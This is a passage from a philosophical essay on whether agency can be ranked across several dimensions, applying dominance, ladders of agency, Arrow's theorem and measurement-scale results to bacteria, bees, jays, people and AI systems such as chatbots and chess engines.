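A milder case is harder to explain away. Efficacy depends on acting without help, so a person who needs someone else to open jars has slightly less of it than a bacterium, at least on a fine enough scale. The person therefore doesn't dominate the bacterium. If having more agency requires dominance, the person doesn't have more agency than the bacterium, which hardly anyone would accept.

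The philosopher Ruth Chang describes a similar pattern in comparisons of value in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. She argues that even if happiness and the pleasure of eating are incomparable as contributions to a good life, the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal may well be comparable with the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. She calls a very good instance of a value "notable" and a very poor one "nominal". We can often compare a notable instance of one value with a nominal instance of another, even if we cannot compare the two values in general.

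We can rank the person above the bacterium without knowing whether planning matters more than efficacy in general, because the person is far ahead in planning and only slightly behind in efficacy. Dominance depends only on which system is higher in each respect, not on by how much, so it leaves unranked many pairs that people rank without hesitation.

Locked-in syndrome fits the pattern less neatly. The bee has the highest level of efficacy and the person has the lowest, so the bee's lead is as large as the scale permits. To treat that lead as nominal, one would have to argue that even full efficacy adds little to agency compared with the ability to plan and reflect. That may well be true, but the levels on the five dimensions do not establish how important efficacy is.

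Chang's pattern also requires something that both items contribute to, as the life goal and the coffee both contribute to a good life. Someone who thinks that "agency" is only a label for five separate capacities, with no overall respect in which to compare systems, could say that the person in the jar example merely has more of most of the five.

### Ranking with a range of weights

Sen treated dominance as a starting point. Listing the things that matter gives each a positive weight without specifying its size. Fixing exact weights would rank every pair, but Sen thought this was overambitious. He proposed limiting the weights to ranges, possibly wide ones, and ranking one item above another if it scores higher on every weighting within those ranges.

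Suppose system A has a level of 3 for planning and 1 for autonomy, while system B has 1 for planning and 2 for autonomy. In short, A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 2), and neither dominates. Let *w* be the weight on planning and 1 − *w* the weight on autonomy. The scores are:

A: 3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

B: 1*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − *w*

A scores higher when 1 + 2*w* is greater than 2 − *w*, which means when *w* is greater than 1/3.

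| Weight on planning | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

If people agree only that the weight on planning is between 0.4 and 0.7, they can still rank A above B. If they would accept any weight from 0.2 to 0.7, some weights put A ahead and others put B ahead, so the pair stays unranked. They need to check only the two ends of the range, because A's lead grows steadily as the weight on planning rises.

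A third system, C, has a level of 2 on both dimensions, so it scores 2 whatever the weights. If the weight on planning can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, A and C both rank above B, but neither ranks above the other because A's score runs from 1.8 to 2.4. If further argument narrowed the range to between 0.55 and 0.7, A would score at least 2.1 and rank above C as well, and the earlier rankings would still hold because narrowing a range never removes a ranking.

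If every positive weighting is acceptable, system A ranks above system B only when A dominates B. If B is higher on even one dimension, a weighting that gives that dimension nearly all the weight will put B first. If only one weighting is acceptable, the ranking is complete. In *The Concept of Development*, Sen calls the rankings between these extremes "intersection partial orderings" because they keep only the comparisons on which all the acceptable weightings agree.

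The method can rank the person with locked-in syndrome above the honeybee. The bee leads by three levels on efficacy, and the person leads by at least one level on each of the other four dimensions. If efficacy has weight *e*, the bee's lead on it is worth 3*e*. The other four dimensions have a combined weight of 1 − *e*, so the person's lead on them is worth at least 1 − *e*. The person scores higher whenever 1 − *e* is greater than 3*e*. This is true if efficacy has less than a quarter of the total weight, however the rest is divided among the other four dimensions.

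All of this assumes that numbers from different dimensions can meaningfully be added. Levels that show only order do not justify that assumption, so the figure of one quarter illustrates the method and is not a finding about people and bees.

The meaning of the weights is also less clear for agency than for living standards. Sen's weights express how valuable different parts of a life are, and he suggests basing them on either the person's own values or standards that a society widely shares. A bacterium has no view of its own agency, and there may be no shared standard for how much efficacy contributes to being an agent. The purpose of a comparison could supply a standard. If the purpose is to decide whether a being matters morally, efficacy seems irrelevant, so its weight should be close to zero, and the person ranks above the bee. To judge how much a system can do without human help, someone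 might divide all the weight equally between autonomy and efficacy, and the bee would then lead by 2.5 to 1.5.

When acceptable weightings disagree about which of two systems has more agency, the pair remains unranked. If each weighting is a legitimate way of making "more agency" precise, the comparison is vague, like the comparison of the two balding men. Other philosophers would call the two systems incomparable. Sen was content to leave such gaps, and saw "no great failure in the inability to babble". Economists are still developing the idea of partial rankings. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) argue in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* that such rankings can guide policy on pandemics or the global environment even when people disagree about how much inequality matters.

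### Ladders of agency

Another way to avoid choosing weights is to arrange agency in stages, so that a system higher up has everything that a lower one has and something more. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes a tower with four floors:

- Darwinian creatures have a fixed design, which natural selection keeps or discards.
- Skinnerian creatures also try out different actions and repeat the ones that pay off. The psychologist B. F. Skinner studied this kind of learning.
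- Popperian creatures test actions against an inner model of the world and reject the worst before trying them. In a phrase of the philosopher Karl Popper's that Dennett quotes, this lets "our hypotheses to die in our stead".
- Gregorian creatures furnish their inner model with tools that others have designed, above all words. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory.

Dennett used his four levels to explain intelligence, but MacDermott and colleagues use them to grade how well agents adapt. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes a ladder for agency itself. Its four rungs are goal-directed, intentional, rational and shared agency, which arose in that order among human ancestors. Econlib's *Cooperation Requires Large Brains* explains the stages: early vertebrates could set goals, early mammals could change their strategies, apes could predict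 what other animals would do, and humans could pursue a goal together.

A ladder avoids mixed pairs only if its rungs are nested, so that each rung includes all the lower ones. If we write 1 for each rung a system has and 0 for each it lacks, four rungs give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations, but only five are nested: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. Of any two different combinations among these five, one dominates the other, so the ranking is complete, with ties between systems on the same rung. But if a system has only the first and third rungs (1010), neither it nor a system at 1100 dominates the other.

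Dennett's floors are nested by definition, since Skinnerian creatures are a subset of Darwinian creatures, and each later group is a subset of the one before. Tomasello's stages are nested because of how they work. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* describes a reflective tier in great apes that monitors the executive tier below it and can interrupt an action to solve a problem. Without an executive tier, the reflective tier would have nothing to monitor. *Generative models of living development* describes a similarly structured six-layer model, in which higher layers depend on lower ones and reorganise them. For example, reflective agency, which involves explicit anticipation and evaluation, builds on skilled bodily action such as running and grasping.

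Nesting can fail even among living things, because an ability that seems to presuppose another may not. Dennett asks whether anyone could multiply and divide without being able to count to ten. That sounds impossible, but some people play the piano brilliantly and cannot read music, and some children with Williams syndrome talk fluently but cannot dress themselves.

Observers can also easily put an animal on the wrong rung. Beavers hate the sound of running water and will try almost anything to stop it, so their dams may look more planned than they are. When a researcher played recordings of running water through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud. Dennett concludes that beavers and humans may build dams in profoundly different ways.

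The rungs are also not sharply separate. Dennett (2018), in *Comment to Clatterbuck*, calls the four kinds of creature "cartoons or caricatures" and describes cases in between. For example, a rat can learn from a single bad experience to avoid a food with a particular smell. This saves it from repeating a dangerous mistake, as a Popperian creature's inner model would, but the rat is easy to trick because it relies on the smell alone. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* likewise objects that Tomasello's lines are hard to draw because many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways. Animals can still be ranked along a continuum without sharp boundaries, unless those in between acquire parts of different abilities in different orders.

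### Artificial systems that skip a rung

An older chess engine with hand-written rules rejects bad moves by working out where they lead, the ability that puts Popperian creatures on the third floor. But the engine learns nothing from its games and may repeat a losing move the next time it reaches the same position, so it lacks the ability that defines Skinnerian creatures, on the second floor. A honeybee learns which flowers are worth visiting. If it does so only by trial and error, it has the Skinnerian ability but lacks the Popperian one, so neither the bee nor the engine ranks above the other.

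Language models are harder to place. MacDermott and colleagues put them on the Gregorian level because they learn a lot from humans during training and can learn more from a prompt. Yet a plain chatbot does not change its later behaviour based on how its answers turn out for users, so it seems to have the highest rung without the Skinnerian one. Arguably, though, the models passed through the Skinnerian stage before release, since developers also train them with rewards, much as Skinner trained pigeons. Whether a rung is missing then depends on whether training counts as the system's own learning, which also affects its rating for autonomy.

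Graded accounts of artificial agency face the same difficulty. They are attractive because they avoid a single threshold, which van Lier and Muñoz-Gil complain typically excludes most animals as well as artificial systems. *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Longin, 2020) proposes a scale from minimal agency, which Longin thinks all AI systems have, to intentional agency, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Longin places a minimal theory of mind between the two, at which a system can track what others are trying to do and where they last came across an object, without having a concept of belief.

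The order of Longin's scale needs further argument. A system that reasoned about its own goals in a world without other agents could have intentions without a theory of mind. Longin also suggests animal agency as a possible middle rung, but this requires a physical body, so a program with beliefs and intentions but no body would skip it. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* argues that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism. If that is right, an AI system doesn't belong on even the lowest rung of Tomasello's ladder, however well it plans.

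One reason for these difficulties is that theorists usually derive their ladders from animals and people. *Interrogating artificial agency* describes the default method in research on action as choosing some model agents, studying how they work inside, and generalising. Dung notes that every living thing has at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, so these dimensions do little to distinguish one animal from another. Any animal that plans also has all three, but engineers can build a planner that never starts anything by itself. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that developers who want more human-like AI could learn from the sequence of designs that evolution produced. Systems built in that order might fit the ladder better.

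One could still rank all systems, with ties, by the highest rung each has reached, but only by treating one high rung as worth more than everything missing below it. If language models are Gregorian, even a chatbot that does nothing until prompted would rank above a scrub jay, which has no words. On the illustrative levels for Dung's five dimensions, the jay dominates the chatbot. The rankings conflict because Dennett's tower grades how a system comes to behave well, not whether it can start or carry out an action without help.

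## Combining the dimensions into one score

Dominance leaves 13 of the 21 pairs of test systems unranked, and ladders of agency fail when an artificial system skips a rung. Ranking every pair requires an aggregation rule, which turns positions on several dimensions into one ranking. One such rule adds up each system's levels, and another counts the dimensions on which each system is ahead.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, suggest a way to study all such rules at once. They examine words like "healthy" and "athletic", whose correct use depends on several dimensions. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into a single ranking, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply its results to dimensions instead of people. For agency, dimensions such as autonomy and planning take the place of voters, and the bacterium, the bee and the other systems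 are the candidates. The analogy is limited because fairness requires an election to give every voter an equal say but doesn't require dimensions to have equal weight, so planning may well count for more than efficacy.

### A majority vote among dimensions

Suppose that one system has more agency than another if it is higher on more dimensions. We can test this rule on the honeybee, the tool-using agent and a character in a video game. The character starts itself, has learned how to play and develops new goals as it goes along, but it can act only inside the game and plans only a few moves ahead. On three of Dung's dimensions, their levels might be:

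| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game character | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Honeybee | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool-using agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The character scores higher than the bee on autonomy and planning, the bee scores higher than the agent on autonomy and efficacy, and the agent scores higher than the character on efficacy and planning. A majority vote across the dimensions therefore ranks the character above the bee, the bee above the agent, and the agent above the character. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts.

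Adding goal-directedness and intentionality breaks this cycle, because the agent is higher than the bee on both. But the majority rule still gives inconsistent results for the seven test systems. Across all five dimensions, the bee ties with the chess engine because each is higher on two, and it ties with the chatbot for the same reason. Yet the engine ranks above the chatbot because it is higher on two dimensions and lower on one. If the engine and the chatbot each had as much agency as the bee, they would have equal agency.

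### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, while still a graduate student, that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. Arrow listed conditions that a good rule should meet and showed that no rule can meet them all. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's version has six conditions, which for agency come to this:

1. Order only: renumbering the levels on any dimension, while keeping their order, does not change the overall ranking. The rule cannot use the size of a lead or compare leads on different dimensions.
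2. Complete ranking: the result is always a consistent ordering of all the systems, with ties allowed but no gaps or cycles.
3. Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for every possible combination of levels.
4. Weak Pareto: a system that is higher than another on every dimension is higher overall.
5. Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: how two systems compare overall depends only on the levels of those two.
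6. Non-Dictatorship: there is no single dimension on which being higher always makes a system higher overall.

If there are at least three systems and a finite number of dimensions, no rule meets all six conditions.

The need for Independence is the least obvious. Consider the Borda count, in which a system gets a point on each dimension for every other system below it. If we compare only the bee and the agent on the three dimensions in the table, the bee wins by two points to one. Now add the chess engine and the chatbot. Both are below the bee and the agent on autonomy and efficacy, which gives the bee and the agent four more points each. But on planning the two new systems are below the agent and above the bee, so the agent gets another two points and wins by seven to six. The bee and the agent haven't changed, and it would be strange if adding other systems to the list could affect which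 of them has more agency.

### Why the conditions clash

A group of dimensions is decisive if being higher on all of them is enough to make a system higher overall, whatever its levels on the rest. Weak Pareto makes the full set of dimensions decisive. A standard proof of the theorem shows that every decisive group with more than one member contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive dimension, which Non-Dictatorship forbids.

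The cycle above shows how this works. Suppose that autonomy and efficacy together are decisive. The bee is higher than the agent on both, so it must rank above the agent overall. Now compare the character with the agent. There are two possibilities:

- The character ranks above the agent. Since it is higher only on autonomy, the rule has followed autonomy against the other two dimensions.
- The character does not rank above the agent. The ranking is complete, so the agent must be at least as high as the character. The bee is above the agent, so it is above the character as well. But the bee is higher than the character only on efficacy, so the rule has followed efficacy against the other two.

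Either way, one dimension has outweighed the other two for one pair. We now show that it does so for every pair. Suppose that dimension was autonomy, and it put the character above the agent. Unrestricted Domain lets us give the systems new levels, so we can place the agent above the bee on every dimension and keep the character above the agent on autonomy and below it on the other two. The character still ranks above the agent by Independence, and the agent ranks above the bee by Weak Pareto, so the character must rank above the bee. Yet we only required the character to be higher than the bee on autonomy, and its position relative to the bee on efficacy and planning could be anything. So autonomy alone settles how these two compare, and similar steps extend this to every other pair.

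### Do the conditions apply to agency?

If all six conditions governed the concept of agency, one system could have more agency than another in some respect but never overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find such a conclusion implausible for most words with several dimensions, because people use them successfully without restricting themselves to one dimension. Their argument is stronger for "healthy" than for "agency", which is more technical and has fewer agreed verdicts. Dominance alone explains many of those verdicts, such as that a jay has more agency than a bee. But hardly anyone doubts that a person who needs help opening jars has more agency than a bacterium, and dominance cannot explain that verdict. So people seem to combine the dimensions in some cases, though it doesn't follow that they could in every case.

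One might instead limit the combinations of levels that a rule must cover, but this is harder to justify once the rule includes artificial systems. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that a rule for ranking people's intelligence could perhaps ignore the possibility of someone with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning, because such a person would be so unusual. A rule for agency might be limited in a similar way if it covered only living things, since the bacterium, the bee and the jay come in the same order on every dimension, apart from some ties. But engineers have already built systems that plan well and cannot start themselves. Dung's other four dimensions depend on goal-directedness, but this does not prevent the clash. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, typical proofs need the full variety of rankings for only three alternatives, and three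 systems can all have goals and still differ freely in the other respects.

### Accepting gaps or cycles

Dominance becomes an option again if the ranking doesn't have to be complete. The economist John Weymark proved that dominance is the only rule that always gives a consistent ranking, possibly with gaps, and meets five other conditions: it uses only order, satisfies Unrestricted Domain, satisfies Independence, treats all dimensions alike, and ranks a system above any that it dominates. D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that ordinary comparisons have as many gaps as this rule leaves, and they see no reason to treat all dimensions alike.

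Without that requirement, other partial rankings become possible. For example, we could check for dominance on the other four dimensions first and use efficacy only to rank systems that are equal on all four. A person with locked-in syndrome would then rank above the bee, and the illness would still count as reducing the person's agency, which it would not if we dropped efficacy entirely. This rule would rank 14 of the 21 pairs, up from eight. The drawback is that if two systems were otherwise equal, the slightest lead in planning would outweigh any advantage in efficacy.

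Someone who gives up transitivity instead can keep the majority rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule based on order alone that covers every combination of levels, treats all dimensions alike, treats all systems alike, and breaks a tie whenever one dimension shifts in a system's favour. But its cycles make it a poor guide to which system has the most agency, because the winner depends on which pair we compare first. If we compare the character with the bee and then the winner with the agent, the agent wins, but if we start with the bee and the agent, the character wins. A few philosophers, such as Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin, accept cycles for "better than", but most think that no "more than" relation can have them. Either way, no score can represent a cycle, because each system would need a higher number than the next, and the last would need a higher number than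 the first.

A milder proposal is to call two systems equal whenever neither dominates the other. This makes every pair comparable without creating cycles, but the ties are inconsistent. The engine would tie with both the bee and the bacterium, although the bee ranks above the bacterium. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that rules that relax Arrow's conditions only by allowing such ties always give a veto to each member of some group of voters. Under this proposal, every dimension has a veto, as it does under dominance.

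### Letting one dimension decide

A rule can also give one dimension priority and use the others only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter of words only when the first letters match. Goal-directedness is the natural choice for agency, because Dung regards it as the most basic dimension. If we rank the test systems by goal-directedness and break ties by autonomy, we get this order: person with locked-in syndrome, scrub jay, tool-using agent, chess engine, honeybee, bacterium, chatbot.

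This list has no gaps or ties, and much of it looks sensible. But the bee is below the engine only because it rates one level lower in goal-directedness, and that rating is uncertain. If an experiment raised the rating from 1 to 2, the bee would pass both the engine and the agent. If the rating stayed at 1, no improvement in the bee's autonomy, efficacy or planning could make up for the difference. Dung's argument for putting goal-directedness first implies that a system with no goals has no agency, but not that every further step in goal-directedness matters more than all the other dimensions combined.

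Asking a panel of experts does not remove the problem. List (2002), in *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem*, considers groups whose members rank the options separately on each dimension. Even if the options on each dimension can be lined up so that every member's preference falls away on either side of a favourite, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant. List suggests hierarchies of dimensions as one kind of procedure still available. For agency, someone would have to choose among 120 hierarchies, one for each possible order of the five dimensions.

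### When adding the levels makes sense

The remaining option is to let the rule use more than the order of the systems on each dimension. If we knew how far ahead each system was on each dimension, and how a lead on one dimension compared with a lead on another, we could add up the leads. Whether we can do this depends on each dimension's scale type, which determines how we may change its numbers without misrepresenting the facts.

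| Scale type | Permissible changes | What the numbers convey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any renumbering that keeps the order | Order | Levels of autonomy |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Order and ratios of differences | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Order, ratios of differences and ratios of amounts | Planning in hours |

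In measurement theory, a numerical comparison is meaningful only if its truth doesn't depend on which permissible scale is used. "This journey took twice as long as that one" meets this condition because if it is true in hours, it is also true in minutes. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" doesn't, because 20 °C is twice 10 °C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, 68 and 50, don't have that ratio.

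Suppose that we measure planning by how many hours ahead a system can plan, and autonomy by ordinal levels from 1 to 3. System A plans two hours ahead and has level 3 autonomy, while system B plans five hours ahead and has level 1. In short, A = (2, 3) and B = (5, 1). Adding the two numbers puts B ahead, but this result does not survive changes in the scales:

| How we write the numbers | Total for A | Total for B | Higher total |
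|---|---|---|---|
| Hours; autonomy levels 1, 2, 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | B |
| Hours; autonomy levels 1, 2, 10 | 2 + 10 = 12 | 5 + 1 = 6 | A |
| Days; autonomy levels 1, 2, 3 | 0.08 + 3 = 3.08 | 0.21 + 1 = 1.21 | A |

Renumbering the top level of autonomy reverses the result, and so does converting the hours to days. Neither change affects what the systems can do, so we cannot tell from the totals which has more agency.

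We can correct for the change from hours to days by multiplying planning's weight by 24. No weight can solve the problem with autonomy, because an ordinal scale lets us make the gap between two levels as large or small as we like.

### Weighted sums and products

Weighted sums are legitimate if each dimension has at least an interval scale and we can compare differences across dimensions. The rule then ranks system *x* at least as high as system *y* when

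*c*₁V₁(*x*) + … + *c*ₙVₙ(*x*) ≥ *c*₁V₁(*y*) + … + *c*ₙVₙ(*y*)

where V₁(*x*) is the value of *x* on the first dimension and *c*₁ is the weight of that dimension. Amartya Sen proved that some rules of this richer kind satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions, and the weighted sum is a natural example.

Measuring the dimensions of agency in a common unit would require us to say, for instance, that the step from waiting for a prompt to acting without one is as large as the step from planning an hour ahead to planning a day ahead. It is hard to see what would make such a statement true. D'Ambrosio and Hedden compare this kind of statement with "This table is heavier than that sofa is heavy", which sounds like nonsense although both objects have a weight. Even with a common unit, we would still have to decide how much each dimension counts toward the score.

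Products need fewer comparisons between dimensions. If every dimension has a ratio scale, we can multiply the values instead of adding them:

V₁(*x*)^*c*₁ × … × Vₙ(*x*)^*c*ₙ ≥ V₁(*y*)^*c*₁ × … × Vₙ(*y*)^*c*ₙ

Economists call this product the Cobb–Douglas form. Changing the unit on one dimension multiplies both systems' products by the same number, so it cannot affect which is larger. Tsui and Weymark proved that if no value is negative and the dimensions have ratio scales with no common unit, this is the only form that always gives a complete ranking, satisfies Weak Pareto and does not react abruptly to tiny changes. But if a dimension has only an order, renumbering its levels can change the ranking. A's product is 2 × 3 = 6 and B's is 5 × 1 = 5, but if we renumber the autonomy levels as 1, 1.5 and 2, A's falls to 4 and B moves ahead.

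Products also have a drawback that matters especially for agency, which is that a zero on any dimension that counts makes the whole product zero. This is right for goal-directedness if a system without goals is not an agent, but wrong for efficacy because it would give a person with locked-in syndrome no agency at all. If we treated the zeros in the illustrative profiles as true zeros and counted all five dimensions, only the jay and the tool-using agent would score above zero.

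We can avoid adding or multiplying levels by counting the dimensions on which a system reaches a threshold. D’Ambrosio and Hedden discuss the linguist Galit Sassoon’s proposal that people judge intelligence this way. If the threshold is level 1, the jay and a healthy adult human both reach it on all five dimensions of agency, so they get the same score. Any two systems that reach it on all five would tie, even if one were higher on every dimension, which violates Weak Pareto.

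### Khmelnitskaya's theorem on mixed scales

Sen's result and Tsui and Weymark's both assume that all dimensions have the same scale type. That is reasonable when the voters are people, but planning is naturally measured in units of time, whereas Dung describes autonomy and efficacy by ordered levels. One could use only the order of the planning measurements, but then Arrow's theorem would apply again. One could also assign sizes to the steps in autonomy, but the scale gives no basis for choosing them. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel 2024) examines whether any rule can combine such dimensions without converting their scales.

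The main result on this question comes from Anna Khmelnitskaya. It concerns at least three items and dimensions that fall into two or more groups, with no comparisons between dimensions in different groups. Each group has one of seven kinds of scale: ordinal, with or without comparisons between the dimensions inside the group; interval, with full comparisons, comparisons of differences only, or none; or ratio, with or without comparisons. The rule must give a complete ranking. For agency, the other conditions are:

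- Unrestricted Domain: the rule works for any numbers on the dimensions.
- Pareto Indifference: two systems that are equal on every dimension tie overall.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Weak Pareto, as in Arrow's theorem.
- Continuity: if one system is higher overall, a small enough change in its levels or the other's does not alter this.
- Informational Invariance across Subgroups: permissible changes to the numbers, made separately in each group, leave the overall ranking as it was.
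- Weak Subgroup Nondictatorship: the overall ranking does not depend on one group alone.

No rule can meet all these conditions. A rule that meets the other conditions must ignore every group except one, even for breaking ties. If the dimensions in that group cannot be compared with one another, the rule must also ignore all but one of them. Hedden and Nebel find this incredible, because it is hard to see how something could be a dimension of a concept if it never affects how the concept applies.

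To see where the result comes from, suppose system C does not plan ahead and has an autonomy level numbered 0, while system D plans one hour ahead but is one autonomy level lower, numbered −1. Then C = (0, 0) and D = (1, −1). Suppose a rule ranks D above C. We can measure planning in thousands of hours and renumber the lower autonomy level as −1,000, which turns D into (0.001, −1,000). By Invariance, D must still rank above C. The same holds for any positive number for planning and any negative number for autonomy, so the slightest amount of planning outweighs any shortfall in autonomy. By Continuity, the system with less autonomy must rank at least as high as C even when its lead in planning shrinks to zero, so having less autonomy no longer counts against it.

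If the rule had ranked C above D, the same argument would have shown that planning was irrelevant. The rule also can't rank them equally, because it would then have to tie C with (2, −0.5) as well, which is higher than D on both dimensions. The full proof extends the argument to all comparisons and to larger groups of dimensions.

Dung's dimensions do not strictly meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows every real number as a value on every dimension, but the number of hours a system can plan ahead cannot be negative, and a scale with three or four levels does not allow arbitrarily small changes. Such differences can matter, since Tsui and Weymark's product rules can give weight to several dimensions only if no values are negative. But the example of C and D needed no negative hours, so it would be unwise to rely on these differences to defend an overall ranking of agency.

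### Ways around the theorem

Hedden and Nebel consider dropping Continuity, which would permit rules that put some dimensions first. They show that rules still have extreme consequences if they keep the other conditions and let every dimension at least break ties. In the example, such a rule could use autonomy to rank systems with equal planning, but it would have to let either the smallest amount of planning or the smallest shortfall in autonomy override everything on the other dimension.

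Another option is to let the overall ranking depend on more than the levels. D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that agility might matter less to a horse's athleticism than to a basketball player's. Similarly, efficacy might count for less in a person than in a machine, so two systems with the same profile could differ in agency. Hedden and Nebel suspect that when a dimension's importance seems to vary between kinds of thing, we have not yet found the fundamental dimensions. This plausibly explains the locked-in case. Perhaps the relevant dimension is how well a system could act on its goals with suitable equipment, in which case the illness would leave the person's level nearly unchanged. But that would replace one of Dung's dimensions, and it would not help us combine the dimensions on the new list.

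### Hedden and Nebel's reply

Hedden and Nebel's preferred answer is that the Invariance condition rests on too restrictive a view of measurement. Suppose that one observer's figures for the length, width and height of some objects are all twice another's. The first observer may believe that each dimension is twice as large, or the two may agree about the objects' size, with the first measuring in half-inches and the second in inches. We can't tell which from the figures alone.

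The argument about C and D depends on overlooking this distinction. If D's planning goes from 1 to 0.001 because we wrote the same hour in a larger unit, the change cannot affect which system has more agency. But the conclusion that the slightest planning outweighs any lack of autonomy is about a different system, one that really plans only 0.001 hours ahead, or less than four seconds. A rule can reasonably rank that system differently.

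According to Hedden and Nebel, the theorem's conditions are plausible only if we read the numbers in incompatible ways. Independence assumes that the same number on a dimension always stands for the same degree, whereas Invariance is plausible only if it can stand for different degrees, because the scale may have changed. They propose applying the rule to the degrees themselves, such as "one hour", rather than to numbers such as 1. A change of unit then makes no difference, because 60 minutes and one hour are the same length of time.

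The theorem still holds for degrees if we add a condition that corresponds to Invariance. But this condition is much stronger than it first appeared, because it requires the overall ranking to stay the same even when the systems themselves change, provided that the changes preserve the structure of each dimension. For example, if every system planned a thousand times further ahead, the ratios between their planning horizons would stay the same, so the overall ranking would have to stay the same too. Hedden and Nebel accept that some concepts, such as being bigger, may satisfy this condition, but see little reason to impose it on all concepts. It looks implausible for agency. If one system has more autonomy and another plans further ahead, which of them has more agency may well depend on whether the second plans seconds or weeks ahead.

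Without this condition, rules that combine different scale types are easy to construct. Hedden and Nebel illustrate one that picks a standard amount or difference on each richer dimension and a set of numbers for each ordinal one, then adds the results. For systems A and B, we could decide that the difference between level 1 and level 3 of autonomy counts as *h* hours of planning. A, which plans two hours ahead, would get 2 + *h*, and B would get 5. Renumbering level 3 as 10 would no longer change the scores, because the rule refers to the level, not its label. A ranks above B if *h* is more than 3, and below B if it is less.

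The reply therefore removes one argument that overall agency is impossible. It does not establish that the difference in autonomy is worth any particular number of hours of planning, and Hedden and Nebel do not claim that their sample rule is right for any concept. That rule assumes that each extra hour of planning adds the same amount of agency, which is doubtful if the step from one hour to two matters more than the step from 100 to 101. The reply also does not show that agency has a complete ranking, since Hedden and Nebel assume completeness here and cite other work that defends it.

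D'Ambrosio and Hedden expect that choosing among the possible rules will take further conditions, perhaps specific to each concept, and allow that it may be indeterminate which rule is correct. For agency, firm judgements about particular cases could exclude some rules. Anyone who is sure that a person with locked-in syndrome has more agency than a bee can reject every rule that ranks the bee higher. But few people have a firm view on whether the ability to learn and form new goals is worth more or less than three hours of planning. If both answers remain acceptable, D'Ambrosio and Hedden's account makes the comparison between A and B vague.

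## Measures that give agency a single number

Weighing dimensions against one another is difficult, so some researchers calculate a single number directly from what a system does. If the same formula applies to the honeybee and the chess engine, either one scores higher or they tie. But any formula with one output allows such comparisons, even if it measures something other than agency, such as body weight. Each measure therefore needs a separate argument that it measures agency.

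Two of the most carefully defined measures start from Dennett's idea that a system has a goal if ascribing the goal to it helps people predict what it does. Both use probabilities to define "helps people predict" exactly, but in different ways.

### The probability that a system is an agent

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that leads straight from its inputs to its outputs, while an "agent" chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. Any physical system can be described in both ways, but one description usually works better. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. The agent description works better for the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a device description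 would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

The calculation has three steps:

1. List the possible devices, give each a weight, and work out how probable each makes the observed behaviour. The weighted average is *M*<sub>d</sub>.
2. Do the same for possible agents, with one for each goal and an allowance for mistakes. The weighted average is *M*<sub>g</sub>.
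3. Assume that the system was equally likely to be a device or an agent before anyone observed it, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation was that the triangle could respond only to its last move and whatever was in front of it, and the agent explanation was that it had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the device explanation was far more probable. When it moved at random, neither explanation predicted its path well, and the probability that it was an agent was 8%. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanation did, which gives a probability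 of 940/941, or 99.9%, that it was an agent.

On another route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The agent explanation did about 98,000 times better here, so the wandering triangle was more probably an agent than the one that went straight to its goal. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours.

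That makes sense for a probability, but not for a degree of agency. Someone may be 99.9% sure that one animal is a dog and only 60% sure about another seen in the dark, but the first isn't more of a dog. Likewise, a thermostat isn't half an agent just because the two explanations of it are equally good. If we watched the bee and the chess engine for long enough, both would probably score close to 1, and any remaining difference might only reflect how long we had watched each. In Carnap's terms, the formula helps with the classificatory question of whether something is an agent, not the comparative question of which of two agents has more agency.

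The probability also depends on the observer, and Orseau and colleagues call it subjective. In one test, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another. It looked like a device until they added goal-changing agents to the list. They also warn that one way of weighting devices may make everything look like an agent, and they suggest lowering the weights on agents to compensate.

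### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

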